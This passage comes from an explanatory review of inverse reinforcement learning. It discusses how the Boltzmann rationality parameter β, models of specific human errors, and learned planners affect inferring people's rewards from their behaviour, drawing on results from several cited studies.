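Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule in another way, which makes β easier to interpret. Suppose the learner knows only that a person settles for options that are good enough, and that these fall short of the best by an average of ε. The distribution that assumes the least beyond this is the exponential one, and each value of ε corresponds to exactly one β. At the junction between the café and the park, a wrong turn earns 2 less reward than the right one. With β = 1, the person takes the wrong turn 12 per cent of the time, so the average shortfall is 0.24. With β = 0, the average shortfall is 1.

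Choices can look random even when people make no mistakes. Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people always choose their best option, but that each option's value includes a small, changing part that the observer can't see. For example, a driver might take a different route one day to pass a bakery. The choices are exactly noisily rational if these hidden parts are independent across options and occasions and follow the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets out this equivalence.

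So β can account for lapses of attention, passing whims, small miscalculations and minor features that the learner left out, as long as they vary from one choice to the next. That may be enough for many practical purposes.

### What happens when β is wrong

A learner often has to guess β, and in one important case the guess does little harm. A person is *soft-optimal* if they choose by the exponential rule now and plan on the basis that they will keep choosing by it later. Their action values satisfy

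Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and the sum runs over actions. If we multiply both equations by β, then β and R appear only as the product βR. Someone with β = 1 who values the café at 8 therefore behaves exactly like someone with β = 2 who values it at 4. A learner that assumes β = 2 when it is really 1 will infer rewards half their true size, but the ranking of options and the best plan will stay the same.

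β had a large effect in the earlier junction table because the reward for reaching the right place was fixed at 8, so the learner couldn't rescale it. The size of the reward also matters when an assistant is deciding whether a trip to the café is worth a taxi fare, or when a learner pools data from people with different levels of noise.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound on the harm. They consider a learner that is itself soft-optimal and uses its inferred reward function in several environments. The extra loss from a wrong β is at most

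(β_true / β_assumed − 1)² × C,

where C measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour responds to the scale of the reward. If the true β is 10 per cent above the assumed one, the loss is at most 0.01C, and at 20 per cent it is at most 0.04C. More demonstrations do not remove it. The loss arises because the learner ends up acting with the demonstrator's level of randomness instead of the level it assumed. A learner that simply took the best action under the rescaled rewards would choose correctly.

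This result is reassuring, but the proof covers only very small errors. It requires the rescaled reward function to stay close to the true one, and the permitted distance shrinks roughly with the square of the number of steps in the task. With the settings from the paper's experiments (100 steps and a β of 20), that distance is about 0.000005, for reward weights with an overall length of up to 1. The bound also doesn't cover errors that aren't noise. Theorems about other errors in the demonstrator model are much less encouraging.

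### Estimating β

Behaviour reveals only the product βR, so measuring β requires knowing the reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) therefore begin with a calibration phase, in which they give people a known goal, ask them for feedback as if the goal were their own, and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable. They estimate β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stopping a robot, because steering a robot well may be much harder than picking the better of two paths.

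In simulated grid worlds, β was fitted to five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. When feedback was very noisy, a learner with the fitted β did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one given the true value. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases, and in a study with real people.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, so a learner that is unsure of β should assume a lower value, meaning more noise. The learner in this test chose among about 1,000 candidate reward functions after five pieces of feedback, so it could not always compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry as follows. If the person never errs, the true reward function is among the best-fitting candidates whatever β the learner assumes. If the person does err, the probability of that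 mistake under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. At the junction, someone who wants the café turns right with probability 0.27 at β = 0.5 but 0.0025 at β = 3, so a learner that assumes β = 3 comes close to ruling out the café after one mistake.

The value of β also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. Jeon and colleagues simulated people who made no mistakes and found that demonstrations were the most useful feedback at first, but that comparisons became more useful later. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even if it was the same for both.

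### Low β as a warning

A low estimate of β can also mean that something is missing from the learner's list of possible reward functions. Andreea Bobu and other roboticists proposed using it to detect this in 2020. For example, a robot carrying a mug might consider only speed and height above the table, while its owner keeps pushing the arm away from a laptop. No combination of speed and height makes these pushes look sensible, so the best-fitting β is close to zero under every candidate. The robot can then hold back from drawing conclusions, whereas a robot with a fixed β would settle on whichever wrong reward function fitted best. Similarly, Baker and colleagues' model with a single fixed goal needed a low β to account for detours, which was a sign that the model was missing something.

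However, the robot can't tell from the warning whether the person is careless or its own list is incomplete. The warning also treats all features alike. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out that someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop while paying little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. They give each feature its own β. But each β multiplies that feature's reward weight, so a feature the teacher ignored looks the same as one they don't care about. To tell these apart, Merker and colleagues use variation in the demonstrations to find neglected features and a language model to rule out irrelevant ones. The robot then asks the person to compare paths, telling them which features to look at. In simulation, starting from this diagnosis improved on standard questioning by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could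 ask only a few questions.

### The same mistake many times

The strongest reason to doubt noisy rationality is that, under this assumption, a repeated mistake counts as new evidence each time. Suppose someone wants to go to the café but always confuses left and right, and on ten different days turns right at the junction, towards the park. With β = 1, each turn multiplies the odds in favour of the park by e², or about 7.4. After ten turns the odds are about 485 million to 1. A learner that allowed a 10 per cent chance of this confusion would never go above 9 to 1, because one error would explain all ten turns. Alice's days of waiting are similar.

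Estimating β doesn't solve this. If the learner doesn't know the goal, ten identical turns look like those of a very rational person who loves the park, so it estimates a high β and has no sign that anything is wrong. If the learner first calibrates β by asking the person to find the café, the person goes the wrong way every time and the learner assigns the lowest β available. It then ignores the person's behaviour, which would be perfectly informative to a learner that knew about the confusion. Ghosal and colleagues' results with biased people probably reflect this kind of caution, since a low β keeps the learner from becoming confident in a wrong answer but doesn't correct the error.

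A good fit doesn't guarantee that the assumption is right either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that noisy rationality can explain any policy that gives every action some chance. The learner can set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the action's probability. The exponential rule then returns exactly the observed probabilities, and V is zero everywhere, so later rewards add nothing to the calculation. This works only if the reward function can take any form. Limiting the reward to a short list of features makes a bad fit possible, which is necessary for β to serve as a warning.

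### Counting near-identical options

Another problem arises even when people make no errors. Suppose four paths with equal reward lead to a goal. Three go around the left of an obstacle and are nearly identical, and the fourth goes around the right. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of 0.25, so it predicts that people will go left three times in four. Yet most people would see this as a choice between left and right. Real movements make the problem worse, because an arm can reach for a cup along endless slight variations of the same path.

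Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with 77 online participants. One group chose between two paths, one on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent took the left one. Another group had the same two paths plus two more on the right, similar to the one already there. The standard model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, but 41 per cent took the left path.

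Their repair divides each path's weight by how many similar paths there are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a path, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar its features are to those of another path ξ′, from about 0 for very different paths to about 1 for near-identical ones. The sum runs over all the paths, including ξ itself. In the four-path example, the repaired model divides the weight of each path on the left by 3 and the weight of the path on the right by 1, which restores an even split. For the online study it predicted 47.5 per cent, which was not significantly different statistically from the observed 41 per cent. With only 37 people in that group, the study is better evidence against the standard model than for the exact form of the repair.

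Ziebart and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their model gives equally good paths equal probability. In their example, one of three paths separates from the other two at the first turning. A model with noise in each action gives that path 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. They objected that this depends on where the road branches, which is fair, because the prediction changes for the return journey. But if the other two paths are nearly the same, the model they criticised comes closer to what Bobu and colleagues' participants did.

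Miscounting affects inference as well as prediction. The standard model gives a demonstration with many close alternatives a low probability and learns too little from it, while it learns too much from a demonstration with few. Bobu and colleagues collected demonstrations from 12 people guiding a robot arm and repeated the inference with different random samples of alternative paths. In a task of keeping a mug away from a laptop, the repaired model gave more consistent results from a single demonstration when the samples contained up to 100 paths, but the advantage disappeared at 300. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent. The repair also requires knowing which features make two paths seem alike to a person. This adds an assumption about people to a model that was attractive mainly because it needed so few.

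## The case for modelling specific human errors

A learner that assumes noisy rationality may predict a daily smoker's behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the smoker wants, because some people smoke every day while wishing they could quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to argue for including known human errors in the demonstrator model. The learner then infers the errors and the reward function together from the same behaviour.

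In their model, a person has a reward function R, beliefs b about the state of the world, a type Y (whether they discount hyperbolically, and if so whether they foresee it), a degree of impatience k and a rationality parameter β. The learner applies Bayes' rule to all five at once:

P(R, b, Y, k, β | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, b, Y, k, β) P(R, b, Y, k, β)

To find the probability of a reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

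The junction between the café and the park shows what this adds. Suppose the joint learner starts with even odds on the two goals and β = 1, as before, but allows a 10 per cent chance that the person has mixed up the two places. The person turns right, reaches the park, sees where they are and walks back towards the café. Assume that walking back is worth 2 more than staying to someone who wants the café, and 2 less to someone who wants the park. For a learner that allows only for noise, the two moves cancel out and the probability of the café stays at 0.50. The joint learner raises it to 0.64, and raises the probability of a mix-up from 0.10 to 0.29.

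### How an error enters the calculation

A perfect planner works out the value of each state with a rule called the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The planner values each action by averaging the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows over the possible next states s′, then takes the action with the highest value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) represent errors as changes to parts of this rule in *Human irrationality*. Other researchers' models fit the same scheme.

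| Error | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
| Too little weight on later rewards | Lower γ |
| Short planning horizon | Count only the rewards in the next h steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divide a reward t steps away by 1 + kt |
| False belief about the current state | Average over the states the person thinks possible |
| False belief about what actions do | Replace P with the probabilities the person believes |
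| Optimism | Raise the probability of each outcome according to its value |
| Limited attention | Remove the unnoticed objects from s before planning |

For a hyperbolic discounter, the learner also has to simulate how the person predicts their own later choices. If the person is naive, the simulation keeps measuring delays from the present. If they are sophisticated, it resets the delay to zero at each future choice, because they foresee that they will discount from that moment when they choose.

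### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues tested their model on walks through a small grid of streets with several places to eat. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent temptation. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 at once and −10 a step later, while a meal at a vegetarian café is worth −10 at once and 20 a step later. With k = 1, someone who is three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café values the doughnut at 0.5 and the meal at 1.19, so they set out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, they value the doughnut at 5 and the meal at 1.67. A naive person goes in, while a sophisticated one takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

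A learner that sees the naive person's walk concludes that the person either chooses very randomly or gave in to temptation. If it was temptation, the café must have a higher overall reward than the doughnut, because the person headed for it, but not so much higher that they could resist the doughnut.

If the longer route leads towards a closed noodle shop, another explanation is that the person may have thought the shop was open. The model keeps both explanations and links belief to preference, so if the person was confident that the shop was open, they probably like noodles.

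The model was also given three trips by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the vegetarian café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the café as noise.

When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result doesn't rule out an even split. Two other experiments give better support. In one, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had seen earlier trips to the café. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible of four explanations. In the other, 71 people without this information wrote their own explanations. They and the model agreed on the top three of four types, and both ranked false beliefs and simple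 preferences above temptation. In the model, temptation explains the walk only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. As with the earlier maze experiments, agreement with onlookers doesn't show that the inferences are correct.

Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that, even with a correct model of discounting, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally contains too little information about the reward function to identify the best policy.

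### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

Someone who misunderstands a machine's controls can plan well and still perform badly. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such a person as noisily rational within the world they believe in. The learner first watches them attempt tasks whose reward functions it already knows. It looks for the beliefs T̂ that make their actions most probable, using the same T̂ for every task but separate action values for each task i:

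Q_i(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

It then keeps T̂ fixed and uses it to infer unknown reward functions.

The first stage needs several tasks because, with only one, any action makes sense if the person believes it leads straight to the goal. Far fewer beliefs can explain the person's attempts to reach many different goals.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a person on a 7 × 7 grid who had mixed up the four direction keys. Ordinary IRL failed to learn the person's rewards, but it learned them accurately once it used an estimate of the person's beliefs about the keys. A method that inferred the beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the method that estimated the beliefs first. This counts against the most ambitious form of joint inference. Evans and colleagues' learner considered only a few possible beliefs, but a learner that has to consider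 a wide range of them probably needs some tasks with known goals.

In one study, 12 people played a game that involved landing a spacecraft between two flags. They played as though they underestimated gravity, and the best-fitting T̂ was a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one. An assistant worked out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then gave the real craft the command that would bring it closest to that point. With this help, people landed much more often and crashed much less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

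This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs were useful. However, the assistant also slowed the craft by 30 per cent on average, which might have helped even if the account of people's beliefs were wrong. The assistant also never inferred a reward function, so the evidence for better reward inference comes only from the simulated grid.

### Limited attention

The driver who ignores ice has a different problem, because something is missing from the world they plan in. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, a driver first picks a set C of objects to pay attention to, then drives as well as possible in a world that contains only those objects. The probability of picking C is

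P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + Σ λ_i n_i(C)).

Here V(s, π_C) is how well the resulting plan does in the real world, and |C| is the number of objects in C, with 1 subtracted for the effort of thinking about each one. The last term multiplies the number of objects of each kind i in C by λ_i, the driver's bias towards noticing that kind. If λ is −10 for ice, including a patch of ice subtracts 11 in total, so the driver will tend to notice the patch only if noticing it improves the expected outcome by more than 11.

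The learner can't observe C, so it adds up the probability of the trip over every possible set. In a test with 1,000 simulated drivers, this method, called *attention-aware inverse planning*, recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well but biases about parked cars poorly. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so their behaviour reveals little about it.

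A second test used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while 215 simulated drivers took turns in one car, each paying attention to only one other vehicle per trip. From 80 trips per driver, about 12 minutes of driving, the method recovered three biases that affected which vehicles a driver watched, depending on how those vehicles were moving. In both tests the learner was given the reward function, and the behaviour came from the same model it was fitting. The results show that a learner can measure these biases under good conditions, but not yet that measuring them helps it infer what a driver wants.

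A person may also attend to some features of a task more than others, which the separate β values described earlier can represent. If a feature varies widely across the demonstrations, the person may have overlooked it or may not care about it. To find out which, the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) names such features to the person and asks for new demonstrations. It then assigns the named features a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, so the new demonstrations largely determine those features' reward weights.

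In a study, 12 people taught a real robot arm in this way. When the robot named the neglected feature, its behaviour improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. New demonstrations made its behaviour worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had only watched the robot's current behaviour. The gain is small, and the robot always named the right feature in this study, which it would not always do in practice.

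### Plans made a few steps at a time

A model that ignores all rewards after h steps misrepresents people who want a distant goal but haven't worked out the whole route to it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a model like Alanqary and colleagues', in which the person searches a little way ahead, acts and searches again.

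Each time this simulated person needs a plan, they draw a random limit on how many situations they will consider before acting. The limit averages about 38 with the settings in the main experiments. They explore outwards from where they are, choosing the next situation s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/τ), where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and τ sets how random the search is. When they reach the limit, they head for the last situation they chose. They plan again only when they reach the end of the plan or something unexpected happens.

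The algorithm for inferring the goal, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, simulates many such people in parallel:

1. It creates a set of hypotheses, each with a goal drawn from the prior, an empty plan and the same weight.
2. When a new observation arrives, it moves each hypothesis forward one step. If the hypothesis has a plan for this step, it follows the plan. Otherwise, the algorithm runs another short search.
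3. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis.
4. If a few hypotheses have most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones.
5. It can then revise the surviving hypotheses, by trying a goal close to the person's current situation or by planning again from about the point where the hypothesis and the person parted. A standard acceptance rule keeps these revisions from distorting the probabilities.
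6. It adds up the weights of the hypotheses that share each goal, which gives the goal's probability, and waits for the next observation.

The algorithm plans only as far as the observations require, whereas a standard noisily rational learner has to solve the whole task for every possible goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model also treats backtracking as evidence about a person's goal. In one test, a character in a maze picks up a key, walks on and then turns back for a second key. Eight people who watched this first thought a yellow gem was the more likely goal, then switched to a blue one, which was behind two doors. The noisily rational learner kept favouring the yellow gem, because under that model people quite often undo what they have just done. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, a character who wanted the yellow gem would have little reason to fetch another key, while one who wanted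 the blue gem might notice only late that they needed it. A failed plan, such as wasting a key on the first of two doors, can be informative for the same reason. Across ten mazes, the model's inferences correlated at 0.89 with people's judgements, compared with 0.51 for the noisily rational learner.

The comparison is closer when the measure is whether the learner picks the true goal. The researchers tested a noisily rational learner that had the benefit of seeing the paths in advance, which would be impossible in real use:

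| Task | Plan search, early | Noisy rationality, early | Plan search, late | Noisy rationality, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Gems in a maze (3 goals) | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Spelling with blocks (5 goals) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Attacks on computer servers (20 goals) | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

*Share of cases in which the true goal ranked first, a quarter (early) and three quarters (late) of the way through the behaviour, from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.*

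The plan-search model usually recognises the goal sooner, but by the later stage noisy rationality does better on every task. When the noisily rational learner couldn't see the paths in advance, it did no better than chance in the gem maze because it couldn't finish its calculations. Much of plan search's practical advantage therefore comes from needing less computation. The plan-search model also generated the artificial flawed behaviour itself. But on paths produced by five real people, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of gem mazes and 73 per cent of spelling tasks at the later stage, so the model doesn't work only on its own simulated planners.

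### Errors that reveal more than perfect behaviour

An error can even make the reward function easier to infer. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver merging between two cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges the same way however much they care about speed, so watching them reveals almost nothing about this preference. A driver who plans only a short way ahead merges if speed matters little to them, but drives off the road to overtake the car in front if speed matters a lot.

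In a simulation of this task, the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned and had to identify the driver's reward function from four candidates. Chan and colleagues measured success by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly among the four candidates gives 1.386. With a planning horizon of seven steps, the log loss was 1.383, so the learner gained almost no information. The loss fell to 0.824 with a horizon of five and to 0.690 with a horizon of three. A loss of 0.690 is equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of 0.50.

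What matters is how much the person's behaviour changes when their reward function changes. The usual measure is *mutual information*:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the reward function before seeing the person's policy π, and H(R | π) is the uncertainty after seeing it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments an optimal policy reveals nothing about the reward function while a flawed policy identifies it completely. This can happen even if the flaw is ordinary noise. At the junction, someone who never errs turns left whether they prefer the café slightly or strongly. A noisily rational person with β = 1 turns left 73 per cent of the time if the correct turn is worth 1 more, and 98 per cent of the time if it is worth 4 more. A learner who knows β can therefore infer the strength of the preference from how often the person errs.

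Chan and colleagues also tried eight kinds of error in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, at least one degree of error made inference better than it was with a perfect planner. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. This is a lenient test, though, and extreme errors often made inference worse.

The benefit depends on having the right model. When the learner assumed noisy rationality but the person made a different kind of error, inference was far worse, sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes noisy rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, and so gives the true rewards a lower probability than the prior did.

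All of these results come from simulations, and Chan and colleagues describe their work as an analysis, not a practical method. Their one practical suggestion is to train people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot.

### People who are still learning

Errors can also shrink over time. Someone new to films may try several genres before learning that they like thrillers best, and a recommendation system that treats the early choices as settled preferences will infer their tastes incorrectly.

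Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study what an observer can infer from such a person. They first assume only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by treating the person's latest choice as the best one. But no method guarantees that the observer will learn how much better that choice is than the alternatives. Someone who settles on thrillers may find comedies almost as good or unbearable, and their choices may not show which.

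The result is different if the person keeps choosing noisily while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. An observer that knows β can then recover the differences between the rewards from how often the person makes each choice. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding, because here too the observer can infer how strong the person's preferences are from their continuing mistakes.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, instead infer what the person believes at each moment. Their example is watching a friend try out slot machines without seeing what the machines pay. They assume that the friend plays machine a with probability

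q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a).

Here μ_a is the average payout the friend expects from the machine, and σ_a is how unsure they are. The function v rises from 0 to 1, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the observer knows how uncertain the friend was at the start and how much the payouts vary, it can work out σ_a from the number of times the friend has played each machine. It can then invert the formula to get μ_a = κ + σ_a v⁻¹(q_a). The unknown κ cancels out when the observer compares two machines, leaving the difference between the average payouts the friend expects from them.

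This works only while the friend is still exploring. Suppose there are two machines, σ is 1 for both, and v is the cumulative normal distribution. If the observer mistakes a probability of 0.500 for 0.509, its estimate of the difference changes by 0.05. If it mistakes 0.990 for 0.999, the estimate changes by 1.5. Once the friend has nearly settled on one machine, tiny errors in the estimated probabilities therefore cause large errors in the estimated difference. Since the method recovers the friend's beliefs, an assistant that used it to choose a machine would also repeat any mistakes in those beliefs.

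### An endless list of errors

Psychologists have documented far more errors than any of these models includes, and a learner that models the wrong error can infer a badly wrong reward function. This happens in Shah and colleagues' example, where the learner wrongly assumes that a graduate student who is late is a hyperbolic discounter. Adding more errors to the model also takes much more computation. With ten possible values for each of five quantities, the learner has to compute plans for 100,000 different simulated people. Each new error also adds another possible explanation for the same behaviour, so the learner may need more data to reach a conclusion.

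A learner can't avoid choosing a model of human error, because noisy rationality is itself a model of one specific error. Chan and colleagues found that assuming noisy rationality could be worse than learning nothing. They also found that a learner that assumed the right kind of error but the wrong degree often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a low γ and a fixed planning horizon.

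The remedy in the student's case is to include both explanations and compare how well they fit the evidence. The student started writing a month before the deadline, which someone prone to putting off tedious work would be less likely to do. A learner that considered both errors could therefore count the early start as evidence that the student had misjudged how long the work would take. But this works only if someone has already included the planning fallacy. The learner would have to discover any unlisted errors from data.

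## The case for learning people's errors from data

A learner that fits its demonstrator model to behaviour could discover errors that nobody has listed. If graduate students always underestimate how long a paper will take, a learner that has watched enough of them should learn this, even if its designers don't know about the planning fallacy.

Shah and colleagues tested the most direct form of this idea. They treated behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function and an environment into a policy. They used a neural network to learn the planner, which noisy rationality fixes in advance.

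### What the learner still has to assume

Some assumptions are still necessary, because if the planner can be any function, every reward function fits the behaviour equally well. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This rules out a planner that is just a list of what the person did in each place, unconnected to what they wanted. It also rules out some real people, such as someone who plans car journeys carefully but puts off every piece of writing.

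Knowing that a person plans the same way in every task is not enough to infer what they want. Someone who walks straight to a café may want to be there and be good at getting what they want, or they may hate the café and always do what they like least. Both explanations predict the same walk, and both describe a person who plans consistently across tasks.

The learner needs one of two further assumptions to exclude the second explanation. The first is that the person's goals are known for some of the tasks, as in the calibration methods of Reddy and Ghosal. Someone then has to supply those goals, and the person has to make the same kinds of errors in the other tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, which fails for anyone whose errors usually defeat their purpose.

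### Running a planner backwards

Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, which imitates value iteration, a standard way of solving the Bellman equation. Each layer of the network makes one sweep over the map, updating every square's value from the values of its neighbours. The network learns the weights that describe how actions move the person, so it can learn to plan as if, for example, each move were more reliable than it is.

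The network is *differentiable*, meaning that a computer can work out how a small change in any weight or input would change the resulting policy. This makes it possible to fit either the planner or the reward function by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error. With some known rewards, the method has two stages:

1. The learner feeds in the environments and known reward functions, and adjusts the network's weights until its policies match the person's.
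2. It then freezes the weights, guesses a reward function for a new task, and adjusts the guess until the network's policy matches what the person did there.

When no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network on simulated optimal planners and uses it to make an initial guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together. Starting this way builds in the assumption that people are close to optimal.

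### What learning gained and lost

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 demonstrators on random 14 × 14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes sent the demonstrator sideways. One demonstrator was optimal and one was short-sighted. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. An overconfident demonstrator underestimated the chance of going sideways, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other six were noisy versions of these six.

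The learner observed 8,000 policies from each demonstrator. In the version with known rewards, it used 7,000 to train the planner and inferred the rewards behind the remaining 1,000. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same network to imitate an optimal planner or a noisily rational one, regardless of how the demonstrator actually planned. They then planned optimally for each inferred reward function and measured how much true reward the resulting plan earned.

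| Demonstrators | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisy rationality | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, learns from optimal start | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 87 | 75 | 87 | 87 | 96 |
| Six with noise | 47 | 85 | 92 | 86 | 48 |
| All twelve | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

*Percentage of the maximum reward earned with the inferred reward function, averaged from Shah and colleagues' results.*

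The network that learned from known rewards scored about 10 points higher than the one that assumed noisy rationality and about 22 points higher than the one that assumed optimality. But it planned less well than an exact planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner earned 98 per cent and the learned network about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning reduces performance more than learning the errors improves it.

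The breakdown in the table shows that this conclusion holds only for the demonstrators without noise. With them, the exact planner earned 96 per cent even though it made the wrong assumption about five of the six. Shah and colleagues suspect that it scored well because most of these demonstrators still reach the best square, and knowing which square that is is enough for a high score. With noisy demonstrators, the same planner earned 48 per cent, while learning earned 92. The comparison doesn't include an exact planner that allows for noise, which would be the natural alternative to learning.

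Without the optimal starting point, joint training earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward. Yet this version was the best at predicting the demonstrators' moves after the walls had changed, with 72 per cent correct for the optimal demonstrator. A method can therefore predict behaviour accurately while learning a nearly useless reward function.

The experiment also used more data than would be available in practice. Nobody is likely to watch one person carry out 7,000 tasks with known goals, and pooling many people's behaviour would mean also assuming that they all make the same errors.

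### Better planning networks

The network in these tests made only 10 sweeps, so information about a reward could travel roughly ten squares. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, found that the original design reached the goal in well under 40 per cent of 100 × 100 mazes. One reason is that it applies the same movement rule to every square, even those beside walls. Their network computes a separate rule for each square from the map. They also checked the plans from its intermediate layers during training, which made it possible to train very deep networks. With 5,000 layers, the network solved nearly all of the large mazes.

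The objection that learned planners plan poorly is therefore much weaker than it was in 2019, at least in mazes. But Wang and colleagues trained their network on shortest paths, so the result doesn't show that it could learn a biased planner from flawed paths. Extra flexibility may even make that harder. A network with a separate rule for every square can fit an odd detour as a false belief about one square, while a simpler network would have to fit it as a more general error.

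### Learning one person's habits

A learner needs much less data if it starts from good behaviour and learns only how one person departs from it. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A noisily rational model given the commuter's reward function still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones.

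Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential rule to the whole policy:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of following policy π. The model in effect assumes that a person draws one policy and keeps it, so what they do today is evidence of what they will do tomorrow. If someone has taken route A for four days, the model predicts that they will take it again on the fifth.

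This suggests a remedy for repeated mistakes. Take the person who wants the café but turns right towards the park on ten different days. Suppose people follow one of two policies, always left or always right, the correct one is worth 2 more in total, and β is 1. The first right turn raises the odds in favour of the park to 7.4 to 1. The other nine don't change the odds, because anyone following the always-right policy would make all ten turns. Under ordinary noisy rationality, the odds reached 485 million to 1.

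Real tasks have far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network that takes in the current state and 1,000 random numbers, with each set of numbers producing a different policy. Training favours policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. They also build in the assumption that a person usually does the same thing in the same situation. This stage uses the environment and the reward function but no human data. A second network then learns from simulated play to predict a person's next action from their earlier ones.

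The researchers tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Within games of about three minutes, the method predicted players' actions nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people. Noisy rationality did no better than guessing. Part of this gap came from the many moments when players did nothing, and leaving those out improved noisy rationality's predictions, though they were still worse than those of the other two models.

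Laidlaw and Dragan gave the model the reward function throughout and left reward inference to future work. They argue that if noisy rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone. That is a good reason to doubt noisy rationality, but it doesn't show that the new model would recover the right reward. If the learner doesn't know what the commuter values, four days on route A could also mean that they like route A.

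Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, makes a smaller change by letting β vary from state to state. The model can then represent someone who is careless at one confusing junction and careful everywhere else. It still treats their errors at that junction as noise, so it can't represent a consistent tendency to turn the wrong way.

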